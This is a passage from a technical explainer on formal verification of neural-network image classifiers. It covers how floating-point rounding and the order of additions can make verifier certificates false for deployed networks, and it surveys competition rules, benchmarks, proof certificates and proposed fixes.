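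SobolBox, an even plainer example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and returns "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the organisers counted 1,122 of them as correct, the third-highest number of any tool. They also counted 55 of its answers as wrong, and the penalties helped put it in last place.

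A "violated" verdict therefore has to be true of one floating-point execution, while a "holds" verdict usually comes from reasoning about real numbers and is checked against an execution only if a competing tool finds an input that violates the property. This difference matters most when the tools use different precisions, which the rules allow. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU mode, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU.

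Suppose the smallest margin by which a property holds is one ten-millionth in exact arithmetic, and ONNX Runtime's rounding error is ten times larger. A careful 64-bit tool returns "holds", which is true of the exact-arithmetic model. If a second tool finds an input where rounding makes the margin negative, the first tool loses 150 points even though its proof is correct. If instead the exact margin is slightly negative but rounding makes it positive in ONNX Runtime, a genuine counterexample to the exact-arithmetic model fails the check, and a tool that wrongly returns "holds" can avoid the penalty.

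### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The organisers ran into this problem while preparing the 2025 report. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), a message to the participants, describes inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers decided to publish two sets of results. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property in the evaluation environment, and the second allowed an error of one millionth.

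| Tool | "Holds" verdicts counted as correct, no tolerance | The same, with tolerance | Wrong answers, no tolerance | The same, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

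Changing the rule by one millionth turned 433 accepted "holds" verdicts into wrong answers. Each tool gained exactly as many wrong answers as it lost correct "holds" verdicts. Most of the 433 came from SobolBox, which does not really prove anything, but 51 came from four other tools. In the ranking, only fifth and sixth place swapped.

It would be a mistake to read those 51 as false proofs. A tolerance makes the property harder to satisfy, so a tool can be right about the original property and still lose to a counterexample that only violates the stricter one. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rules in 2026. The new procedure has three parts:

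- The input must lie exactly within the stated limits.
- The organisers run it in a fixed environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of whichever machine the team chose.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "holds" from another tool. If it only comes within 0.0001 of doing so, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample refutes nobody.

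Two tools can now give opposite answers to the same instance and both earn 10 points. This seems reasonable for a contest, since it spares teams heavy penalties over differences in the last few digits. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a network is safe, because a borderline instance gets no definite answer. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They acknowledge that ONNX Runtime's output is itself rounded, and that a borderline counterexample may still change status depending on how the network is run.

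Fixing the environment makes the check repeatable, but the check covers only one library on a CPU, and a product may run the same file on a GPU or through a compiler.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

If the main check on a proof is that nobody has found a counterexample, one way to test verifiers is to give them networks with known counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to do this. The hard part is hiding the counterexamples from the adversarial attack that most verifiers run first, a quick search that adjusts the input step by step towards a wrong prediction. If the attack succeeds, the tool returns "violated" without attempting a proof.

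Each counterexample starts as a random change to an ordinary input, within the permitted distance ε, and a randomly chosen wrong class. Training then pursues two conflicting aims. The first is to make the network choose the wrong class t over the right class y at the planted input x*, by minimising

max(0, f_y(x*) − f_t(x*) + λ).

This reaches zero once the wrong class leads by λ, so it doesn't push the lead any further. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the planted input easier to find. The second aim is for the network to classify all other nearby inputs correctly. In each pass through the data, an attack searches for misclassified inputs and training corrects them. Correcting one batch tended to undo earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues kept the attack's results from several recent passes and trained on them together.

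They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every counterexample it found, along with any planted input that the network classified correctly. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They also mixed in ordinary instances so that a developer could not pass by never returning "holds". The benchmark exposed bugs in NeuralSAT, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which some of the same researchers develop.

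The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a version for the competition. Its public 2025 description stated that every instance had a counterexample, which revealed the safe strategy. The 2026 description refers only to "some specifications" with planted counterexamples.

A false "holds" on a planted instance is strong evidence of an error in the verifier, whether from a programming mistake, an invalid shortcut or accumulated rounding. But a tool can pass this test without having its proofs tested, either by timing out on every planted instance or by using an attack good enough to find the planted input first. The ordinary instances have no known answer, so a false proof there can go unnoticed.

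SoundnessBench is also poorly suited to finding the implementation gap. Training makes the wrong class score higher than the correct one by a chosen margin at each planted input. If that margin is larger than the rounding error, the input violates the property both in exact arithmetic and in the deployed code, so a verifier that ignores the network's rounding can still get every instance right. Exposing such a verifier requires networks for which the property holds in exact arithmetic and fails only when a machine runs the code.

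Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests whether verifiers wrongly report that a property holds or that it is violated. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, and encoded each as a network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution. The correct verdict is therefore known for every instance, including the 50 where the property holds. However, the networks are synthetic, and the known verdicts again concern exact arithmetic.

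### Proofs that a second program can check

Testing can only catch errors on the instances in the test. The alternative is to have the verifier output evidence for each verdict, which a simpler program can then check. A "violated" verdict already comes with a counterexample, but a "holds" verdict needs much more evidence because it has to show that no input violates the property. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the effort is worthwhile because verifiers are too complex to verify directly, whereas a proof checker can be small.

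Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce such a certificate. As *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains, checking it comes down to a tree and a classical theorem called the Farkas lemma. The tree records how Marabou, like Reluplex, split ReLUs into active and inactive cases until only linear constraints remained. The lemma states that a set of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers y such that

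yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Some weighted sum of the inequalities cancels every variable and leaves a false statement about numbers. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take hours.

The toy classifier from the first section makes a convenient example. Its input x is at least 3/4, class B always scores 1/2, and class A's score a equals 2^24 + x − 2^24. A counterexample would need a ≤ 1/2. In exact arithmetic the large terms cancel, which leaves three inequalities:

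- −x ≤ −3/4
- x − a ≤ 0
- a ≤ 1/2

With every multiplier equal to 1, the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −1/4. This is false, so no counterexample exists and the certificate is valid.

The first checker for Marabou's certificates was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so some of the doubts about the verifier also applied to the checker. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct. If a verdict passes this check, anyone who trusts Imandra can accept it without having to trust Marabou's code or its rounding.

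They still have to trust that the certificate describes the right network. The toy classifier's certificate contains the equation a = 2^24 + x − 2^24, but the 32-bit program that adds from left to right computes something different. A better checker can't fix this, because every step of the proof is valid.

Changing what the certificate describes could extend the proof to the network's execution. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines Marabou's proofs with simplified networks from CORA, in which a neuron's bias can be a range of values instead of a single number. The ranges are meant to reduce the computation that verification needs, but in principle someone could widen them to cover each neuron's worst rounding error as well. That would require a proven bound on the error for a particular environment.

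Certificates are also tied to the verifier that produces them, and Zhou and colleagues point out that they can't be used to test most other tools. The competition doesn't require them yet, but its 2025 and 2026 reports list proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal. If it adopted them, it would have to decide how to score cases like the toy example, where one team could submit a valid certificate and another an input that violates the property in ONNX Runtime, and both would be right.

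### Number types in VNN-LIB 2.0

To settle such a dispute, the query has to state which arithmetic it is about, as VNN-LIB now requires. Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 on the mailing list vnn-list on 14 December 2025. Leaving out the line that gives the version number, a query for the toy classifier could look like this:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
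  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.75))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.75))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The last line restricts the query to inputs where class A scores no higher than class B. The types must match those in the ONNX file, and a query cannot mix them. Comparing a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one is an error, even though the conversion would be exact. If a query uses "real", it must use it for every type. The tool then checks only that the input and output shapes match those in the file.

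With "real", the only correct answer to the toy query is that no counterexample exists. With "float32", the answer depends on the order of the sum. The declared type determines which values the inputs and outputs can take, but it leaves that order to the definition of the ONNX operators. Roy and colleagues designed the language to accept a formal definition of ONNX once one exists.

Uptake of version 2.0 has been quick. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. When a tool couldn't read something in the new format, it fell back to version 1.0, which has no number types. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from next year. They may also need to adapt their check on counterexamples, which Ladner and colleagues describe as the same ONNX Runtime test for every query. Under that test, a tool could answer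 a "real" query correctly and still lose 150 points because of a rounding error.

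## Image classifiers that pass verification and change with the machine

Researchers at MIT and the University of Szeged in Hungary have deliberately searched, mostly in small image classifiers, for the kind of machine-dependent counterexamples that the competition's organisers found by accident. Papers from 2020 and 2021 showed that a complete verifier could wrongly certify a network as robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a verifier can account for all of its own rounding and be correct about the exact-arithmetic model while the deployed network misclassifies almost every image.

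### Searching for inputs that refute a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns robustness into an optimisation problem. All the constraints are linear, but some variables must be whole numbers. MIPVerify first finds bounds l and u on the input x of each ReLU. If l is negative and u is positive, it describes the ReLU's output y with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

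y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y to equal x, and setting a = 0 forces y to be 0. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then looks for the permitted input with the smallest margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. If that margin is positive, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust. Gurobi computes in 64-bit floating point and guarantees no bound on its rounding error.

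Jia and Rinard trained two networks of the same design, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. One classifies small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The MNIST network was provably robust for 94.63% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network for 44.73% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

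Rounding can only overturn a verdict when the margin is close to zero, and few test images are that close. So Jia and Rinard made their own borderline images, in three steps:

1. Dim a test image until MIPVerify can still prove robustness, but no longer can when the brightness factor drops by another ten-millionth.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input with almost the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that input, keeping each change that lowers the margin, for up to 1,000 rounds.

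The last step works because, at this scale, almost any change to the input changes the rounding errors, and those errors can affect the scores much more than the change itself does. The errors also differ between implementations, so Jia and Rinard searched separately for each of five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution. They used 32 images from each collection, all of which MIPVerify had proved robust before any dimming.

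| How PyTorch computes the convolution | MNIST counterexamples (of 32) | CIFAR-10 counterexamples (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. In 18 cases, the third step was unnecessary because the network already misclassified the input from the second step. Many searches failed because the verifier ran out of time, so more counterexamples probably exist.

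These results show that a "holds" verdict from MIPVerify is not a guarantee against someone who can choose the input. They can't be used to estimate how often a certificate for an ordinary photograph is false, because every image was dimmed to the limit of what the verifier could prove. Murray later studied that question.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, which overestimates the range of each score. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so the overestimates kept it from wrongly certifying any of those. Jia and Rinard then built a network whose weights they chose for the attack. CROWN certified it, and they found counterexamples for all five implementations. They attribute this to a common shortcut. When a verifier has proved that certain ReLUs are always active, it merges the layers around them into a single matrix,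 but the deployed network still computes the layers one at a time and rounds after each.

Jia and Rinard warn against allowing for rounding error by proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that this margin is large enough. Someone who controls the weights may also be able to increase the rounding error by scaling up the network's scores.

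### A fault that only the solver missed

Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify on networks with a planted fault. Whether the fault appears depends on a sum in which two huge terms cancel and leave 1, much like the sum in the toy classifier. In their setup, the deployed network adds the terms in an order that gives the right answer. The solver uses a different order and gets 0, which wrongly rules out the fault. Both use 64-bit arithmetic, so the difference comes from the order alone. Users have little control over the order, because commercial solvers rearrange problems in ways their makers usually keep secret.

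They first tested 8,500 variants of a very small network, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every one, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. They then added the fault to WK17a, an MNIST classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For the original WK17a, MIPVerify reports an adversarial error of 4.38%, which is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one permitted input. MIPVerify reported the same figure for the version with the fault, although the correct figure is 100% because every test image has a misclassified neighbour at most 0.05 away.

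This failure is more basic than a deployment mismatch because the altered WK17a misbehaves in exact arithmetic as well as on the machine, so the verdict is false in both cases.

Zombori and colleagues also ran quick, unsystematic tests on other verifiers:

- Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images they tried.
- nnenum returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images and "unknown" for the rest.
- RefinePoly returned "safe" for 33 of 980 images and reached no verdict on the others.
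- ReluVal found the fault in the very small network, but could not process WK17a.

RefinePoly's errors are surprising because it is based on DeepPoly, whose developers say that it handles floating point soundly. However, RefinePoly also calls a solver like MIPVerify's. In 2026, Tsao and Talbot warned that this kind of combination may be unsound even when one part is sound. They also used a more recent version of Gurobi to solve six equations with sines and cosines, for which another solver computes ranges guaranteed to contain a solution. Three of the six values in Gurobi's answer fell outside the closest matching ranges, by a few hundredths of a trillionth. Such an error is harmless in most uses of a solver, but it could change a verdict that depends on the sign of a tiny margin.

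A simple defence worked against the planted fault. Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left WK17a's accuracy at 98.11%. The huge terms then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1, so it isn't lost in rounding. About half the time, the remainder has the sign that permanently disables the fault. In a version where the fault still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. A certifier could repeat the test with new random changes, or approve the altered network instead of the original.

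Ordinary attacks also revealed the fault, one of them for more than 90% of images, but neither of the attacks that Zombori and colleagues tried revealed a modified version. They expected other numerical tricks to get past their defence too, and concluded that a reliable verifier must account for implementation details, including the order of operations.

### Why careful intervals are not enough

A verifier that rounded every bound in the safe direction would not have missed this fault. The usual way to do that is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. The rules for a ReLU network are short:

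- *Addition:* [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- *Multiplication by a weight w:* w·[a, b] = [wa, wb] if w is positive or zero, and [wb, wa] if w is negative.
- *ReLU:* [a, b] becomes [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

Applying these rules layer by layer is called interval bound propagation. It is fast, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

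Symbolic bound propagation keeps some of these connections. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. To bound a score, it substitutes these expressions backwards until only the inputs are left. The two copies of x then cancel. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of operations at about n²N³ for n layers of up to N neurons each.

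With directed rounding, both methods have theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not give them practical soundness. A sum of three numbers is enough to show why. In 64-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 has no representation. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, compares the ways of adding 1, 1 and 2^53, whose exact sum is 2^53 + 2:

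| Order of the sum | Machine's result | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

If a machine adds 2^53 and 1 first, the exact sum is halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2^53. Adding the second 1 gives 2^53 again. A verifier that adds in this order rounds the lower bound down to 2^53 both times and the upper bound up to 2^53 + 2, then 2^53 + 4. If the verifier adds the two 1s first, nothing needs rounding, and its range is the single number 2^53 + 2.

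If the property is "the sum is greater than 2^53", a verifier that adds the 1s first reports that it holds. This result is true in exact arithmetic, and the verifier's calculation involves no rounding error. A machine that starts with 2^53 gets a sum of exactly 2^53, which violates the property.

This can't happen when the machine uses the same number format and order of operations as the verifier. If p is at most q, then p rounded is at most q rounded, so the machine's partial result stays between the verifier's two bounds at every step. If the order differs, the range is still guaranteed to contain the exact result, but not the machine's.

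Extra precision in the verifier can therefore make things worse, since a longer significand gives exactly 2^53 + 2 in every order.

Symbolic methods have the further problem that substitution produces sums no machine computes. In the toy classifier, the two terms of 2^24 cancel when the method combines them, leaving A's score equal to x. Unless the method allows for the machine's rounding, it returns "holds" for every order of addition, including the one in which the 32-bit program chooses the wrong class.

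### The cost of covering every order

A verifier could account for every order of addition by computing the lowest and highest results that any order can give. The number of orders grows extremely fast with the number of terms. If a + b and b + a count as the same, there are 3 ways to add three numbers, 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and more than 10^184 ways to add a hundred. A single neuron commonly sums a hundred products, even in a small network like WK17a.

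The search doesn't have to check every possibility. Because rounding never reverses order, the lowest result for a group of terms always comes from splitting the group in two and adding the lowest results for each part. But the search still has to try every possible split, and a hundred terms have about 10^30 subsets. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

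A verifier can avoid this search by accepting a looser range. The general error bound for a sum, given in the first section, holds for every order of addition. For 1, 1 and 2^53 it is just over 2, so the range runs from about 2^53 to about 2^53 + 4 and contains every result in the table. But the bound allows for the largest possible rounding error at every addition, and each layer passes its wider ranges on to the next. In a deep network, the final ranges may be too wide for the verifier to prove anything.

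### One classifier, several environments

To show that real software can trigger the problem, Szász and colleagues built versions of an MNIST classifier whose predictions depend on the number format or the order of additions. They ran these versions in PyTorch and Flux, a machine-learning library for the Julia language, on a CPU and a GPU, with two batch sizes. The classifier got 98.11% of the test images right in some environments and 0.11% in others.

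The higher figure is the same accuracy that Zombori and colleagues measured for WK17a. The lower figure means the classifier got 11 of the 10,000 test images right. Random guessing would get about 1,000 right, so the classifier was reliably choosing a wrong class in these environments.

Batch size is the easiest of these settings to overlook. An engineer who tests images one at a time and an operator who processes them in groups may run different floating-point programs, even if they use the same model file on the same computer.

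Szász and colleagues also ran several well-known verifiers on their altered networks, with separate tests for features of the environment such as precision and order. A verifier fails a test if it certifies a network that misbehaves in that environment. There were two tests that every verifier failed.

A verifier can pass one of the other tests without modeling the deployment environment. It may just have computed the critical sum in an order or format that produced a wide range. In the example with 2^53, a verifier that starts with the large number correctly does not certify the property, while one that starts with the small numbers certifies it, even though both apply the same rules equally rigorously.

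An adversary made the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a network whose predicted class depends on the order of a sum. One of the tests also wasn't triggered in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried, so for that test they showed that the verifiers don't cover every possible order, but not that any common library uses the harmful one.

The result matters most to anyone who accepts networks from outsiders. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues describe an authority that certifies AI systems. In both cases, the supplier may know more about where the network will run than the company or authority checking it.

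Running the test images on the deployment machine would have revealed the fault in Szász and colleagues' classifier immediately and with almost no effort. It would not have caught the fault in WK17a, because that fault doesn't affect any ordinary test image.

### Fixing the environment, or covering all of them

Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to assume a known deployment environment. Jia and Rinard had already asked developers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. Specifying the environment would make clear what a verdict means, but it would also limit the verdict to one setup. On parallel hardware, the operator would first have to force the software to add numbers in a fixed order.

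At least one verifier, GPUPoly, reportedly avoids this problem. Müller and colleagues, who built it as a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, say it covers all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. To get floating-point soundness, they carry out every computation in interval arithmetic. They had to write their own GPU code because existing libraries don't support interval arithmetic. They report that GPUPoly can prove robustness for a network with a million neurons and 34 layers in about 34.5 milliseconds.

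According to Murray, GPUPoly uses directed rounding to account for its own errors. To account for the network's errors, it widens every product to the next representable number on each side. It allows no margin for the additions, and a comment in the code says that the user may perform them "in any order". Murray takes this claim as given.

In theory, the allowance covers 1, 1 and 2^53 but not a longer sum. One example is the sum of ten 1s and one 2^53, all with a weight of 1, in 64-bit arithmetic. Widening lowers 2^53 to 2^53 − 1 and each 1 to slightly less than 1. If GPUPoly adds the small terms first, their lower bound is just under 10. Adding 2^53 − 1 gives just under 2^53 + 9, which rounds down to 2^53 + 8. A machine that starts with 2^53 and adds the 1s one at a time stays at 2^53, which is below the computed lower bound. Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, and trained networks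 rarely add numbers of such different sizes, so it is unclear whether this matters in practice.

The effect of GPUPoly's allowance for rounding also depends on the number format. Murray ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers and measured the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for the network's rounding didn't lose any certificates. But most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, and in GPUPoly's 32-bit mode the share fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST and to 0.02% or less on the other four. Murray attributes the near-total losses to GPUPoly's own 32-bit rounding, which builds up as the verifier substitutes backwards through the layers.

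In slides dated 11 February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers from the Szeged group, FPSoundIBP (IBP usually stands for interval bound propagation) and FPSoundSymbolic. Both use a new algorithm that accounts for how the order of addition affects floating-point sums. According to Szász, this is the only approach that can bound the numerical errors that the altered networks exploit. The slides say the work is being prepared for publication, but no paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there are no public figures yet for how fast these verifiers are or how many of the certificates issued by ordinary verifiers they fail to reproduce.

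The deployed arithmetic can also be changed so that the order of operations doesn't affect the result. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the values that neurons pass on to multiples of some number s and the weights to multiples of another number t. Every exact product and sum is then a multiple of st. If the implementation's error is always less than half of st, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of st recovers the exact answer. The resulting network is coarser and has to be trained and verified in that form.

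Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, consider the remedies that Jia and Rinard discuss far too inefficient for the small processors in embedded devices. They propose computing the most significant part of each number first and stopping once no further digits are needed. For example, a ReLU outputs 0 when its input is negative, so the sign is often enough to determine the output. In one image classifier, they counted 8.92 million comparisons and found that the first block of digits, an 8-bit floating-point number, was enough to decide about 92% of them. The convolutional layers never needed more than two blocks. The layers that pick the largest of several neighbouring values sometimes needed far more, up to 1,151, mostly because two values were exactly equal.

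If the method works as intended, the device's decisions will match those of the exact-arithmetic model, so an ordinary proof about that model will apply to them. The extra bookkeeping makes the software version slow, so Kushner and colleagues are designing a circuit to do it. The circuit will have three copies of the parts that handle the leading digits, so that a single flipped bit can't change the result.

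## A formally verified robustness check that issued false certificates

Jia and Rinard's attack worked because a complete verifier certifies right up to the true limit, which leaves no room for rounding. Other methods deliberately overestimate how much a network's scores can change. They fail to certify some robust inputs, but they need only milliseconds per image, and the overestimate might be large enough to absorb rounding errors. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, who had helped prove the code of one such certifier correct, tested this idea on it and found that it issued certificates that were false for the running network.

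### The margin test

The margin at an input x is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a margin can change: if the input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. The network is therefore robust at x, for a radius ε, if

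m(x) > L × ε

for every competing class.

The certifier finds L by multiplying together one number per layer. For a hidden layer, this is the operator norm ‖W‖ of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it needs no factor of its own. For the last layer, the number is the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights, because only that difference matters.

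Suppose a network has two inputs and a hidden layer that doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged. The first hidden value is the score for class A, and the second is the score for class B. The hidden layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of 2, and the difference between the output layer's weight rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has length 1.41, so L is their product, about 2.83. At x = (1, 0.5), the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the margin is 1.5.

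| Radius ε | L × ε | Margin | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.5 | no |

The nearest input where the two scores are equal is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.67. The network is therefore robust at 0.6 too, but the test can't confirm it. L is too high because the last layer isn't most sensitive to the direction that the hidden layer stretches most.

Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson proposed this kind of certification in 2021, along with a training method that keeps the constants small. The constants depend only on the weights, so a program can compute them once and then check each output with little computation.

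### Proving the certifier's code correct

Even a program this simple can issue false certificates because of its own rounding. A classifier with a single linear layer has an exact certified radius, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) computed this radius in floating point and searched for misclassified inputs inside it. They found such inputs for about half of their randomly generated classifiers. Most of these cases also relied on rounding in the measured size of the change to the input, and the rate fell to about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size.

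The violations were often tiny. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and a change of 333.6087764918924 succeeded. But with weights and inputs chosen to produce a large error, the radius was off by about 1,000, which supports Jia and Rinard's warning against relying on a small safety margin. Jin and colleagues instead computed the radius with intervals rounded outwards and used the lower end. None of their attacks on the random classifiers then succeeded.

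Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the program that Leino and colleagues had released:

- For networks with small weights, a safeguard against division by zero made the constants too low. In one test, the program reported that an ordinary digit classifier was both correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images despite their certificates.
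- If all the scores were equal, the program certified the output at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced constants of 0, and the program then certified everything.

Only the third fault comes from floating point. The other two are ordinary programming errors, which exact arithmetic alone would not have prevented.

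Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine must guarantee, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets that guarantee. The certifier's main guarantee is that if it approves an output at radius ε, every input that produces that output is robust at ε. The certifier computes in exact fractions.

They also had to replace the method for computing operator norms. The older program approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. The new program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and is never smaller than the operator norm. Replacing a matrix M by MᵀM squares its operator norm, so after k replacements the program computes the Frobenius norm of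 the result and takes the square root k times. For the hidden layer in the example, whose operator norm is 2, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. The certifier shortens the fractions to 16 decimal places after each round and adds a bound on the resulting error.

The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the relation between the two norms. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier approved 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images could be at most 1.72 points higher. For a CIFAR-10 network, the certifier approved 46.12% of images at a radius of 0.141, but computing the constants took 19 hours.

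The guarantee applies to a network defined in Dafny with real-number arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that actual networks use floating point, but they leave this gap to future work. The verified proof checker for Marabou has the same limitation.

### Two searches for false certificates

Murray first looked for false certificates on the three networks from the 2025 paper, which classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The search starts from a test image and finds a nearby point with a different prediction. It then narrows the line between them to two points on opposite sides of the decision boundary, one of which is certified at a radius that includes the other. Finally, it moves the certified point away from the boundary as long as the certificate remains false.

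This produced 30 false certificates for each network at each of 16, 32 and 64 bits of precision. Murray checked every one in exact arithmetic, confirming the distance, the different predictions and the certifier's approval. At 32 bits, the precision for which the networks were trained, the radii are far too small to matter in practice. An earlier version of the paper reports that some radii at 16 bits were large enough to matter.

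The failures occur at tiny radii because the certifier's cushion against rounding error shrinks with the radius, but the rounding error doesn't. At a small enough radius, the error is larger than the cushion. The cushion comes from overestimating how fast the margin can change. In the two-input example, the true limit near x is 2.24 and the certifier uses 2.83, which leaves a cushion of about 0.59 × ε.

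The second search used conditions closer to practice. It started from test images certified at the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and considered only images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. For each test image, the attack took 200 steps from each of five starting points, rounding every candidate to 8 bits before running the network. The search found no false certificates for the original networks.

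Murray then changed only the networks' biases, to make rounding errors much larger without altering the certifier's Lipschitz constants. On the altered MNIST network, 24 of 9,549 certificates were false at the standard radius. The search also found counterexamples to 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases, so it doesn't apply to the altered networks. But adding biases doesn't invalidate the constants in exact arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues describe the extension as straightforward. The original networks, which have no biases, already show that a proof of the certifier's code isn't enough.

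### Is rounding too small to matter?

The usual reason for ignoring rounding errors in Lipschitz-trained networks is that they are tiny and later layers shouldn't magnify them much, since these networks are designed to have small Lipschitz constants. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) estimate the error at around 10^-8 per layer in 32-bit arithmetic. Voráček and Hein expect the total to be very small, but note that a program could track it and make the certificates sound.

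The evidence mostly supports this expectation for ordinary 32-bit networks. Nobody has shown that any test image's certificate is false at the standard radius for any of the three original networks. A buyer who trusts the supplier and uses 32-bit arithmetic has little reason to worry about the particular failures Murray found.

The argument fails for the networks that Szász and colleagues altered because a small Lipschitz constant limits how much a layer magnifies an existing error, but not how large the numbers in the layer are. Rounding error grows with those numbers, so two networks can have the same constants and very different rounding errors. The main danger is a dishonest supplier, as with the altered networks. The argument is also much weaker at 16 bits, where each rounding error can be 8,192 times larger than at 32 bits.

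### Adding rounding to the test

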